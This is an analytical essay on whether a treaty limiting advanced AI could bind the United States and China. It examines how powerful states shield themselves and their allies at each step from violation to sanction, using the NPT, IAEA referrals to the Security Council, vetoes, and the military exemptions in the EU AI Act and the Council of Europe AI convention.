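# Whether an AI Treaty Could Be Enforced Against the Most Powerful States: Lessons from the Security Council Veto and the Nuclear Regime

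## The steps from a violation to a sanction, and who can stop each one

On 9 September 2026 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspection agency, voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations. Russia and China opposed the move. The Arms Control Association thought action against Iran unlikely because either country can veto sanctions in the Council (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

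Iran's case is an example of a general problem with international regimes, which are sets of agreed rules and the bodies that apply them. States have built regimes to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and researchers now propose one for advanced artificial intelligence. These regimes have no police, so they depend on their members to punish a member that cheats, and a powerful member can often prevent that. Shielding means using power inside or over a regime to stop its enforcement. It is called self-shielding when a state does it for its own benefit, and ally-shielding when a state does it for a friend, as Russia and China would by vetoing sanctions on Iran. Whether an AI treaty could bind the United States or China depends on how much shielding its drafters could prevent, and on whether the two governments would still sign a treaty with those limits.

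### The treaty, the inspectors and the Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was negotiated. They may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. In return, the nuclear-weapon states agree to share civilian nuclear technology with them (Mutalov 2025, *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*).

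The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states, none of which has a veto. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board can formally find a state in non-compliance, meaning that it has broken its safeguards agreement, and refer the case to the Security Council, but it can do little more. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security regimes to inform AI governance, stresses that the agency supplies information and leaves sanctions or force to the Council.

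The UN Security Council has fifteen members. The General Assembly elects ten of them, and the other five are permanent members, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A decision on sanctions needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not block it, and nobody can veto a procedural matter such as the agenda. Two votes in September 2026 show the difference between procedural and other decisions. China and Russia opposed a briefing on the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran, and lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. About a week later, the Council voted on an American draft to extend the mandate of that committee's expert panel. *End of the 'unipolar order'*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports that the count was again eleven to two with two abstentions, but that this time the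 two votes against blocked the draft.

### Seven steps, and a case that went through all of them

A violation leads to a penalty only if every step in a series happens. Iran's first referral, twenty years before its second, shows all the steps. Mutalov covers the early part, and NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, a chronology by an Iranian-American advocacy group, supplies the dates from 2005 onwards.

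1. The rule covers the actor. Iran had joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and so owed the IAEA full safeguards.
2. Somebody detects the violation. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group alleged that Iran was building undeclared nuclear plants, and IAEA swabs then picked up enriched uranium at two undeclared sites.
3. A board makes a finding. In September 2005 the Board of Governors decided that Iran was in non-compliance.
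4. The case moves to a body that can punish. This is the referral, which the Board voted in February 2006.
5. That body decides on sanctions. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and in December it restricted nuclear transfers and froze assets.
6. States and monitors carry the sanctions out. Each UN member applied them under its own law, and Washington added much harsher measures that cut Iran off from trade with many countries.
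7. The violator stays in the regime and bears the cost. Iran remained in the NPT, lost trade and access to foreign currency, and in 2015 accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief.

Russia and China could have stopped this at the fifth step and chose not to. A sanction requires all seven steps, so a state that can reliably stop one of them has little to fear from the other six. Even if no one tried to obstruct the process and each step independently worked nine times in ten, all seven would work a little less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A strong state can make a sanction much less likely than that, because it can pick the step where it has the most influence.

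### How strong states stop each step

At the first step, a strong state can avoid enforcement by negotiating an exemption while the treaty is being drafted, which leaves no rule to enforce against it. The clearest example is the NPT, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons.

A state can prevent detection by keeping inspectors out or by ensuring that the regime has none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, which had more than 50,000 employees according to a count cited by Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned its extent from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992. In August 2022, Russia openly halted American inspections under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

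The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Russia, China and Iran have since said in a joint statement that inspections can fully resume only after the fighting ends and Iran has guarantees against further attack (quoted in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). Three permanent members of the Security Council have therefore contributed to the loss of inspections, the United States by bombing the sites and Russia and China by supporting Iran's conditions for fully resuming them.

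No state has a veto on the Board of Governors, so stopping a finding takes persuasion, much of it over wording. In February 1993 inspectors had strong evidence that North Korea had hidden nuclear material. The Board censured North Korea but, as Mutalov recounts, deliberately left out the word "non-compliance", because a formal finding would have obliged it to report the matter to the Security Council. Between 2003 and 2006 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, avoided the same word in Iran's case by writing of "violations" and "breaches". Neither state was a great power, and the motive was to leave room for diplomacy, but a strong state's friends on a board can use the same tactic. A case can also stop before an official inspection. The United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons,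 which carries out inspections under the treaty banning them, held no official inspection, saying the evidence was "insufficiently substantiated". Wasil and colleagues, who report this, do not claim that Russian pressure was the cause.

A state seeking to delay sanctions would do it at referral, when the IAEA Board reports a breach to the Security Council. The IAEA's founding statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but this doesn't happen automatically. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but needed a separate resolution to report the breach, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That resolution came almost fifteen months later, after three deferrals by the count of ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article. To hold up a referral, a state has to win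 over other board members or persuade them to wait, and both are harder than casting a veto.

The permanent members are strongest at the fifth step. In 2017 the Council resolved that it "will take action" to further restrict North Korea's oil supply if the country launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea tested 90 missiles in 2022. Tightening the oil limit still required a new vote, and when the United States proposed it that year, Russia and China vetoed it, their first veto on North Korea.

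Permanent members can also weaken a resolution without vetoing it. In a resolution, the word "decides" creates an obligation for states, while "calls upon" by most readings does not. In its 1993 resolution on North Korea, the Council only "called upon" the country to comply. In July 2006 Russia and China insisted on keeping a resolution on North Korean missiles outside Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, because they feared Washington would treat a Chapter VII resolution as permission to act alone. A count of vetoes therefore understates the permanent members' influence over the Council.

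Once sanctions exist, a strong state can decline to apply them or can end the monitoring of compliance. The Council capped North Korea's oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year, but according to Mutalov, imports reported in 2019 were about seven times that, with China and Russia the main suppliers. The Council also ordered governments to send North Korean workers home by 2019. Mutalov reports that some 50,000 worked in China and 30,000 in Russia, and that neither government seriously considered expelling them all. Both had allowed the Council to adopt these sanctions. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the panel of experts that monitored compliance.

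The same thing has since happened with Iran. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft that would have kept a similar panel at work for another year (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The committee that the panel serves could not meet because Council members could not agree on a chair. China's ambassador argued that the underlying sanctions had lapsed in October 2025, leaving nothing to monitor. If he is right about the law, the veto did not shield Iran from anything. Britain, France and Germany maintain that they had lawfully restored the sanctions before that date.

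As a last resort, a state can leave the treaty. Article X of the NPT permits a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, weeks after the Board's carefully worded censure, and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed to have left at once, because 89 days of the notice period had already run in 1993. Most lawyers rejected this calculation, but the Council responded only with a statement of concern. It imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Iran's parliament has put withdrawal on its agenda, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports, though the government says it will meet its obligations for as long as it remains a member.

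A powerful state can leave an agreement at less risk than a weaker one. A permanent member of the Security Council that withdrew from the NPT could veto any Council penalty for withdrawing. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran at first continued to comply, but it bore most of the immediate economic cost.

### Protecting a friend and protecting oneself

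Most of the vetoes and evasions above protected an ally, and that kind of protection can lapse. Russia and China let repeated rounds of sanctions pass against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Mutalov attributes Russia's later reversal largely to the war in Ukraine, for which North Korea supplied weapons and then troops. A state's willingness to protect an ally depends on how valuable the ally is at the time, so diplomats can hope to bargain that protection away.

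Self-shielding offers no such opening, because a government's interest in escaping punishment persists when its alliances change. It is also harder to count, because other states seldom bring a case that they know the accused can veto, and without a case there is no vote to record. The two forms can overlap. The North Korea panel that Russia shut down in 2024 had accused Russia of breaking the sanctions, so a single veto protected both countries.

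### The price of strictness

Drafters could try to close these gaps by dropping the exemptions, making inspections compulsory and denying the accused state a vote. But the most powerful states may refuse to join a treaty with such strict terms, and the concessions needed to persuade them may leave the treaty unable to bind them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has run into both halves of this dilemma. It has 187 members and no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded Biopreparat while it was a member. In 2001 the United States rejected negotiators' proposal to add a verification system. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States objected because inspections might expose companies' proprietary information and a determined cheat could still hide its work at undeclared sites. The founders of the United Nations settled the same question the other way. They gave the great powers a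 veto because those powers would not accept the Charter without one.

How serious the dilemma is depends on what a government fears. A state considering a treaty weighs the drawbacks of being bound against the benefit of seeing its rivals bound, and stricter enforcement increases both. If it worries more about a rival's cheating than it values its own freedom to cheat, strict enforcement is a reason to sign. For example, under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, each side let the other's inspectors monitor certain missile facilities around the clock.

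The problem is worse for AI, because the states that most need to be bound are also the best placed to refuse. The NPT could leave five states outside its main prohibition and still achieve much of its purpose, which was chiefly to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An agreement to restrain the most advanced AI systems would lose most of its point if it exempted the United States and China, which Wasil and colleagues call the world's two leading AI powers. Both also hold vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block its own punishment if an AI treaty sent violations there, as the IAEA does. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement might reserve permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations. That could help bring the United States and China in, but it would also give each a way to shield itself.

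## Exemptions written into the rules: nuclear-weapon states and military AI

The NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states stops enforcement at the first step. It dates from 1970, long enough ago for others to judge its benefits and drawbacks. Governments have since written exemptions for defence and national security into two of the first binding legal texts on artificial intelligence.

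### Two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so nothing a government does later can change its classification. China, the last of the five exempt states to qualify, tested its first bomb in October 1964. India tested in 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

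Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states acquire them, but no article stops the five from building more. Article II bars the other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires those members to accept safeguards. Article III also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards cover it.

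Article VI contains the Non-Proliferation Treaty's only disarmament duty, which binds all parties. They must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article gives no deadline, number of warheads or list of measures that would count as compliance, so even a neutral judge would have trouble saying when a state had broken it.

The treaty also gives no body the power to rule on whether the five nuclear-weapon states are meeting their duty to disarm. The IAEA's board could report Iran to the Security Council because Iran had signed a safeguards agreement that the agency administers, and no such agreement covers disarmament. Article VIII provides for conferences, in practice every five years, to review how the treaty is working. These conferences decide by consensus, so each of the five can block a text that criticises it.

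Article VIII also protects the exemption from later change. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, and that majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every party then sitting on the IAEA board. France alone, for example, could block any amendment that would abolish the two classes of state.

### Inspections by invitation

During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspectors would burden their civilian nuclear plants but not their competitors'. President Lyndon Johnson answered in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made offers of their own.

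Under these voluntary-offer agreements, the state lists its eligible facilities, leaving out anything military, and the IAEA selects which ones to inspect. Britain and the United States list all their civilian facilities, with exceptions for national security. The agency selects very few, according to the 2024 figures in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). The table's last column covers complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the facilities under routine inspection. Each state grants or withholds this right in an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with the IAEA.

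| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 storage facility | None |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
| United States | 1 storage facility | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |

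That makes ten facilities in five countries. The agency checked more than 1,300 facilities worldwide that year. India, which is outside the NPT, had sixteen under safeguards, and Pakistan had ten.

France gives an idea of how the selection works. It had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the agency chose three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a fuel plant at Marcoule. Inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 person-days there. (Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its own reporting year.)

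A nuclear-weapon state can also withdraw material from safeguards. Each year the IAEA concludes that the material it safeguards in the five countries either stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements allow. An earlier edition of the same survey, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024), reports that for 2022 the agency added that no material had been withdrawn from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom. The agency gave no such assurance about China or the United States.

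The consequences are very different when the IAEA loses track of nuclear material in Iran. In a confidential report described in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA treated its inability to account for Iranian uranium as a "serious proliferation concern". A nuclear-weapon state would not violate the NPT by moving civilian uranium into its weapons programme if it followed the withdrawal procedure in its agreement. This may also explain why the IAEA selects so few facilities in nuclear-weapon states for inspection. Its budget is limited, and an inspection in France or China can uncover little that the Board could act on.

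### The Marshall Islands go to court

The treaty has no body to judge compliance with Article VI, so one small state, the Marshall Islands, turned to an outside court. The United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between governments. It could build on a non-binding 1996 advisory opinion, in which the court's judges had unanimously held that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

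The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had filed general declarations accepting it. The United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had no such declaration in force and did not agree to be sued, so the cases against them went no further. A separate suit against the United States in an American federal court also failed, because the judges held that domestic courts could not enforce Article VI.

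On 5 October 2016 the International Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. The majority found that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed. In its view, a dispute requires that the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its position. The Marshall Islands pointed to a speech it had given at a conference in Mexico two months before filing, which said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority thought this too general to make Britain aware of a complaint about its own conduct. Judge James Crawford, dissenting, rejected the awareness requirement and argued that the Marshall Islands had taken one side in a long-running disagreement between many states.

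The British case split the court eight to eight, and its president, Ronny Abraham of France, broke the tie. All five judges from the nuclear-weapon states voted to dismiss. Their votes are weak evidence that those states were shielding themselves, because judges sit as individuals and colleagues from Japan and Italy voted the same way. Britain's response to the case is much better evidence. The Marshall Islands could easily have fixed the defect that led to the dismissal by sending London a formal protest and filing again. In February 2017 Britain amended its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons and disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accepted the court's jurisdiction and took part in the case. Any of the four can refuse, so each can in effect block such a case against Britain.

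### An exception for India

Powerful states can also write exemptions for their partners. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, countries that export nuclear technology founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT unless that country put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. India could not meet this condition because it had a weapons programme to protect.

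The George W. Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer, and asked the group for an exception. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other members resisted and pressed for conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. All 45 members agreed to the waiver on 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a statement by India reaffirming its voluntary halt to testing.

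In return, India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. Supporters of the deal argued, correctly, that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that India had received the benefits of the NPT without accepting its central obligation. India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, gives inspectors no complementary access.

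Obtaining a waiver of this kind is harder than casting a veto, because the NSG works by consensus and Washington had to persuade every member. The same rule has since kept India from the full membership it has sought for years, and members again failed to agree in 2025. China maintains that the group has never admitted a country that has not signed the NPT, though the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace cites reports that China has unofficially argued for admitting Pakistan if India gets in. China accepted the waiver in 2008 but has been able to block its extension to full membership.

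### The 2026 review conference

The eleventh NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts and did not submit the last one for adoption. He did not name the countries that blocked agreement, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

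Drafters cut back the disarmament passages well before the conference ended. Between the first draft and the last, according to the United Nations' official press account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), they removed or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that expand or modernise their arsenals, and language on pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. They also removed or weakened the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), drafters also dropped a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February.

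*Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a commentary from the British policy institute Chatham House, identifies the Iran conflict, rather than disarmament, as the main reason the text finally failed. The first draft had mentioned Iran's non-compliance with its obligations. The last version said of Iran only that it could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and that sentence was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept this version and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals was itself "a manifest violation" of the treaty.

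The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected. China's delegate argued that the conference could not pick one part out of a package. Chatham House also counts Iran among the countries that blocked the decision.

Observers disagree about how far the division between the two classes of state explains the three failed review conferences. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. In 2022 the issue was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes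 the 2026 breakdown to American insistence on mentioning Iran's programme, but also criticises "intransigence from the five nuclear-armed states".

Goodman is right about the immediate cause, but the nuclear-weapon states could accept the disarmament section by the last day partly because so little of it was left. The absence of a final dispute over Article VI is therefore weak evidence that they were complying with it. The conference also showed that consensus protects weaker states too. Iran, which is not a nuclear-weapon state, got the word "non-compliance" removed from a document that the United States wanted.

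### What the exemption bought and what it cost

The case for the exemption starts with the NPT's membership of 191 parties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calculates that non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons; five of those ten are the states the NPT exempts. Inspections of the other parties have also improved despite the double standard. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed secret facilities, most seriously in Iraq, but Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system that combines full safeguards with an Additional Protocol.

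It is unclear whether the five nuclear-weapon states would have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without special treatment. Even with it, France and China stayed out until 1992. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments adopted in 2017, offers a more direct comparison because it forbids the weapons to every member. More than seventy states have joined, and none has nuclear weapons. This supports the view that strong states refuse equal rules, at least for weapons they already own.

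The exemption does much less to explain why the other 186 or so members joined, since it put them at a disadvantage. In return they gained a promise that their neighbours would stay non-nuclear, access to civilian nuclear technology, and a commitment in Article VI to pursue disarmament negotiations. Many now say that the Article VI commitment has not been met. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, UNODA recorded "growing frustration" among non-nuclear-weapon states and mounting doubt that the five nuclear-weapon states meant to disarm. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises while neglecting their own. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong verbal support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

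This resentment has its clearest practical effect on inspections. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, oppose making the Additional Protocol a standard requirement, although it is the best tool for finding undeclared facilities. Brazil defends this position by citing a line from the 2010 review conference, under which all states should apply full safeguards and Additional Protocols once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated. The five nuclear-weapon states have thus given other states a respectable reason to refuse stricter inspections, though it may not be the real reason in every case. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine and has technology it wants to keep private, so it might resist more intrusive inspections even if the great powers disarmed.

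No state has left the NPT over Article VI. Viet called a third failed conference "disastrous for this regime" (quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Arms Control Today, 2026), but governments have scheduled the next one for 2031, and the treaty's legal obligations continue. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but notes that it has achieved little on disarmament. Still, on the evidence so far, the exemption has kept the regime from getting the stronger inspections it needs and has weakened its authority.

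### Exempting a purpose instead of a state

Nuclear safeguards contain a smaller exemption that more closely resembles those in AI law, because it depends on how a state uses its material. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a non-nuclear-weapon state remove material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, which in practice means submarine reactors. No state has used the clause yet. Australia, which expects to start acquiring nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2030s with American and British help, is negotiating with the agency over how to keep some checks on the fuel. Egypt has warned that the result will set a precedent, and China has repeatedly put the issue on the agenda of the IAEA's annual conference. In November 2025 the United States also approved nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea.

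The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a much wider exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. The member governments added defence and national security in the Council of the EU the following year.

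That history fits the pattern of states protecting themselves when they draft rules, but there is also a less self-serving explanation. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Union had limited power to regulate it. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The word "exclusively" also narrows the exemption. According to the preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply, and so must a military system that somebody later uses for policing. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not cover the army's use of it.

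The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention unconditionally. Each government decides for itself whether an activity serves national security, since no international body has that role.

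### One model, two owners

Suppose a company and a defence ministry in the same EU country each train a large language model, using the same design, data and chips. Each training run takes 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps engineers use to measure computing work, and the resulting models are identical.

The company intends to sell access to its model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and classifies it as posing systemic risk (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Unless the company successfully contests this presumption, it must notify the European Commission, document the model, test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It faces fines if it fails to do so.

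The ministry keeps its model for its own military work. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on those who put them on the market, which the ministry never does, and Article 2(3) excludes the military system it builds around the model. The ministry does not have to notify the Commission, test the model or report incidents. If thieves copy the model from a badly secured server, the public faces the same danger as if they had stolen from the company, but the ministry has not violated the Act.

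The Council of Europe's convention distinguishes less sharply between a model owned by a company and one owned by a defence ministry. It asks governments to "address" the risks from private companies, through legislation or other measures of their choice, and paragraph 4 exempts the ministry. A further exemption for research and development covers most of the work that either does before its model is ready for use, unless testing the model could interfere with human rights or democracy.

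Cases that mix military and civilian use are harder. If the ministry buys the company's model, the company keeps its duties for the version it sells to the public, but the Act does not cover the ministry's use. The text does not clearly settle whether the exemption covers a model trained only for defence customers, because Article 2(3) refers to AI "systems" and the Act regulates the underlying models in a separate chapter. If the ministry later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to that use, but enforcing it would require someone outside the ministry to learn that the system exists.

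Neither text is an arms-control treaty, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to restrain armies. But copying the exclusion into an agreement meant to limit the most capable AI systems would create a loophole. The NPT exempts a fixed group of states, and a non-nuclear-weapon state cannot escape the ban on bombs by declaring its programme military. Any government could use an exemption based on purpose, and the exemption could cover more systems after the agreement was signed. If the United States or China moved its most advanced training runs from a company to its defence ministry, the agreement would immediately stop covering those runs, and the government would not have broken any rule.

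## Getting a case referred when no state has a veto

When a treaty does cover a state, its other members still have to decide whether that state has broken it. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decide this by vote, and no member has a veto. Majorities in both have acted against friends of Russia and China, and in one case against Russia itself. Without the Security Council, the two organisations can impose only small penalties.

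### From the inspectors to the Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how a case proceeds. Inspectors who find a breach inform the Director General, who must pass their report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it must call on the state to correct it at once, and must report the violation to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not fully comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the agency's full membership can also suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote.

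The Statute sets no deadline for the Board's report to the Council and does not define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew point out in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* that the standard safeguards agreement does not use the word at all. IAEA officials had included a reference to compliance in their draft, but it was dropped during consultations with governments. Under the final text, the test is whether the agency can verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Fisher and Mayhew consider this too broad to serve as a definition, because it would cover a country whose nuclear plants are in a war zone that inspectors cannot safely enter. They see some value in leaving the term undefined, since no two cases have been alike. The lack of a definition also lets a majority of the Board decide that a breach does not count as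 non-compliance.

Article VI of the IAEA Statute gives each of the 35 Board members one vote and settles most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, mistakenly says that a resolution needs two-thirds of the 35 members. That would be 24 votes, one more than the September 2026 resolution on Iran received. The Statute requires two-thirds for the budget and for a quorum, the number of members who must attend for the Board to act. The Board may add other subjects to the two-thirds list, but it has passed several findings and referrals with less. Because abstentions do not count as votes, a resolution can pass with the support of fewer than half the members, as when the Board referred Syria in 2011 with 17 votes.

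The IAEA Statute does not bar an accused state from voting on its own case. A member loses its vote only if the agency suspends it or it owes two years' contributions. The United States, Russia and China can count on seats on the Board, because each outgoing Board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Each would therefore have a vote in any Board decision about itself, though only one of 35.

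### Eight referrals

The Board has referred six states to the Security Council, two of them twice.

| Referral | Board vote (for–against–abstaining) | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Adopted by resolution | Had already imposed sanctions in August 1990, before the Gulf War, and inspections in April 1991, after it; condemned the violations in August 1991 and demanded full disclosure |
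| Romania, 1992 | For information only | Nothing |
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Called on it to comply and to reconsider leaving the NPT |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31–0–2 | Expressed concern; no sanctions until the nuclear test of October 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Consensus, for information only | Welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July; imposed sanctions in December |
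| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Discussed the case in private and took no action |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Held a meeting in October; no new sanctions |

Only the 2006 referral of Iran led the Council to impose new sanctions within a year. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council had already given the IAEA unusual powers there. Romania and Libya wanted to clear up their records. Romania's new government asked for an inspection because it suspected that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. Libya had agreed with the United States and Britain to dismantle its programme.

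The other five cases suggest that the positions of Russia and China matter much more than the size of the majority. Both countries voted to refer Iran in 2006 and then did not block sanctions. But they voted against referring Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia argued that the destroyed building could not pose a threat, and the Council took no action.

Referring a case to the Security Council does not guarantee punishment, as North Korea shows. China opposed the referral in 1993 but supported the one in 2003, and the Council still imposed no sanctions for more than three years. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, mainly blames China's resistance, until 2017, to effective sanctions. He headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time of the second referral. China said it feared that harsh measures would bring down the North Korean government,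 send refugees across the border and leave a united Korea allied with the United States. Goldschmidt accepts these concerns as legitimate but thinks China's resistance led to a nuclear arsenal that North Korea is unlikely to give up. A permanent member risks little by supporting a referral it dislikes, because it can still veto sanctions in the Council.

### Two cases the Board did not refer

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, a little of it to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. They had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. Early in 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and a series of small experiments. The Board discussed both cases and closed them without finding either state in non-compliance or referring it to the Security Council. South Korea is a treaty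 ally of the United States, and Egypt has long been one of the largest recipients of American military aid, so critics could reasonably suspect that both were shielded because of their ties to Washington.

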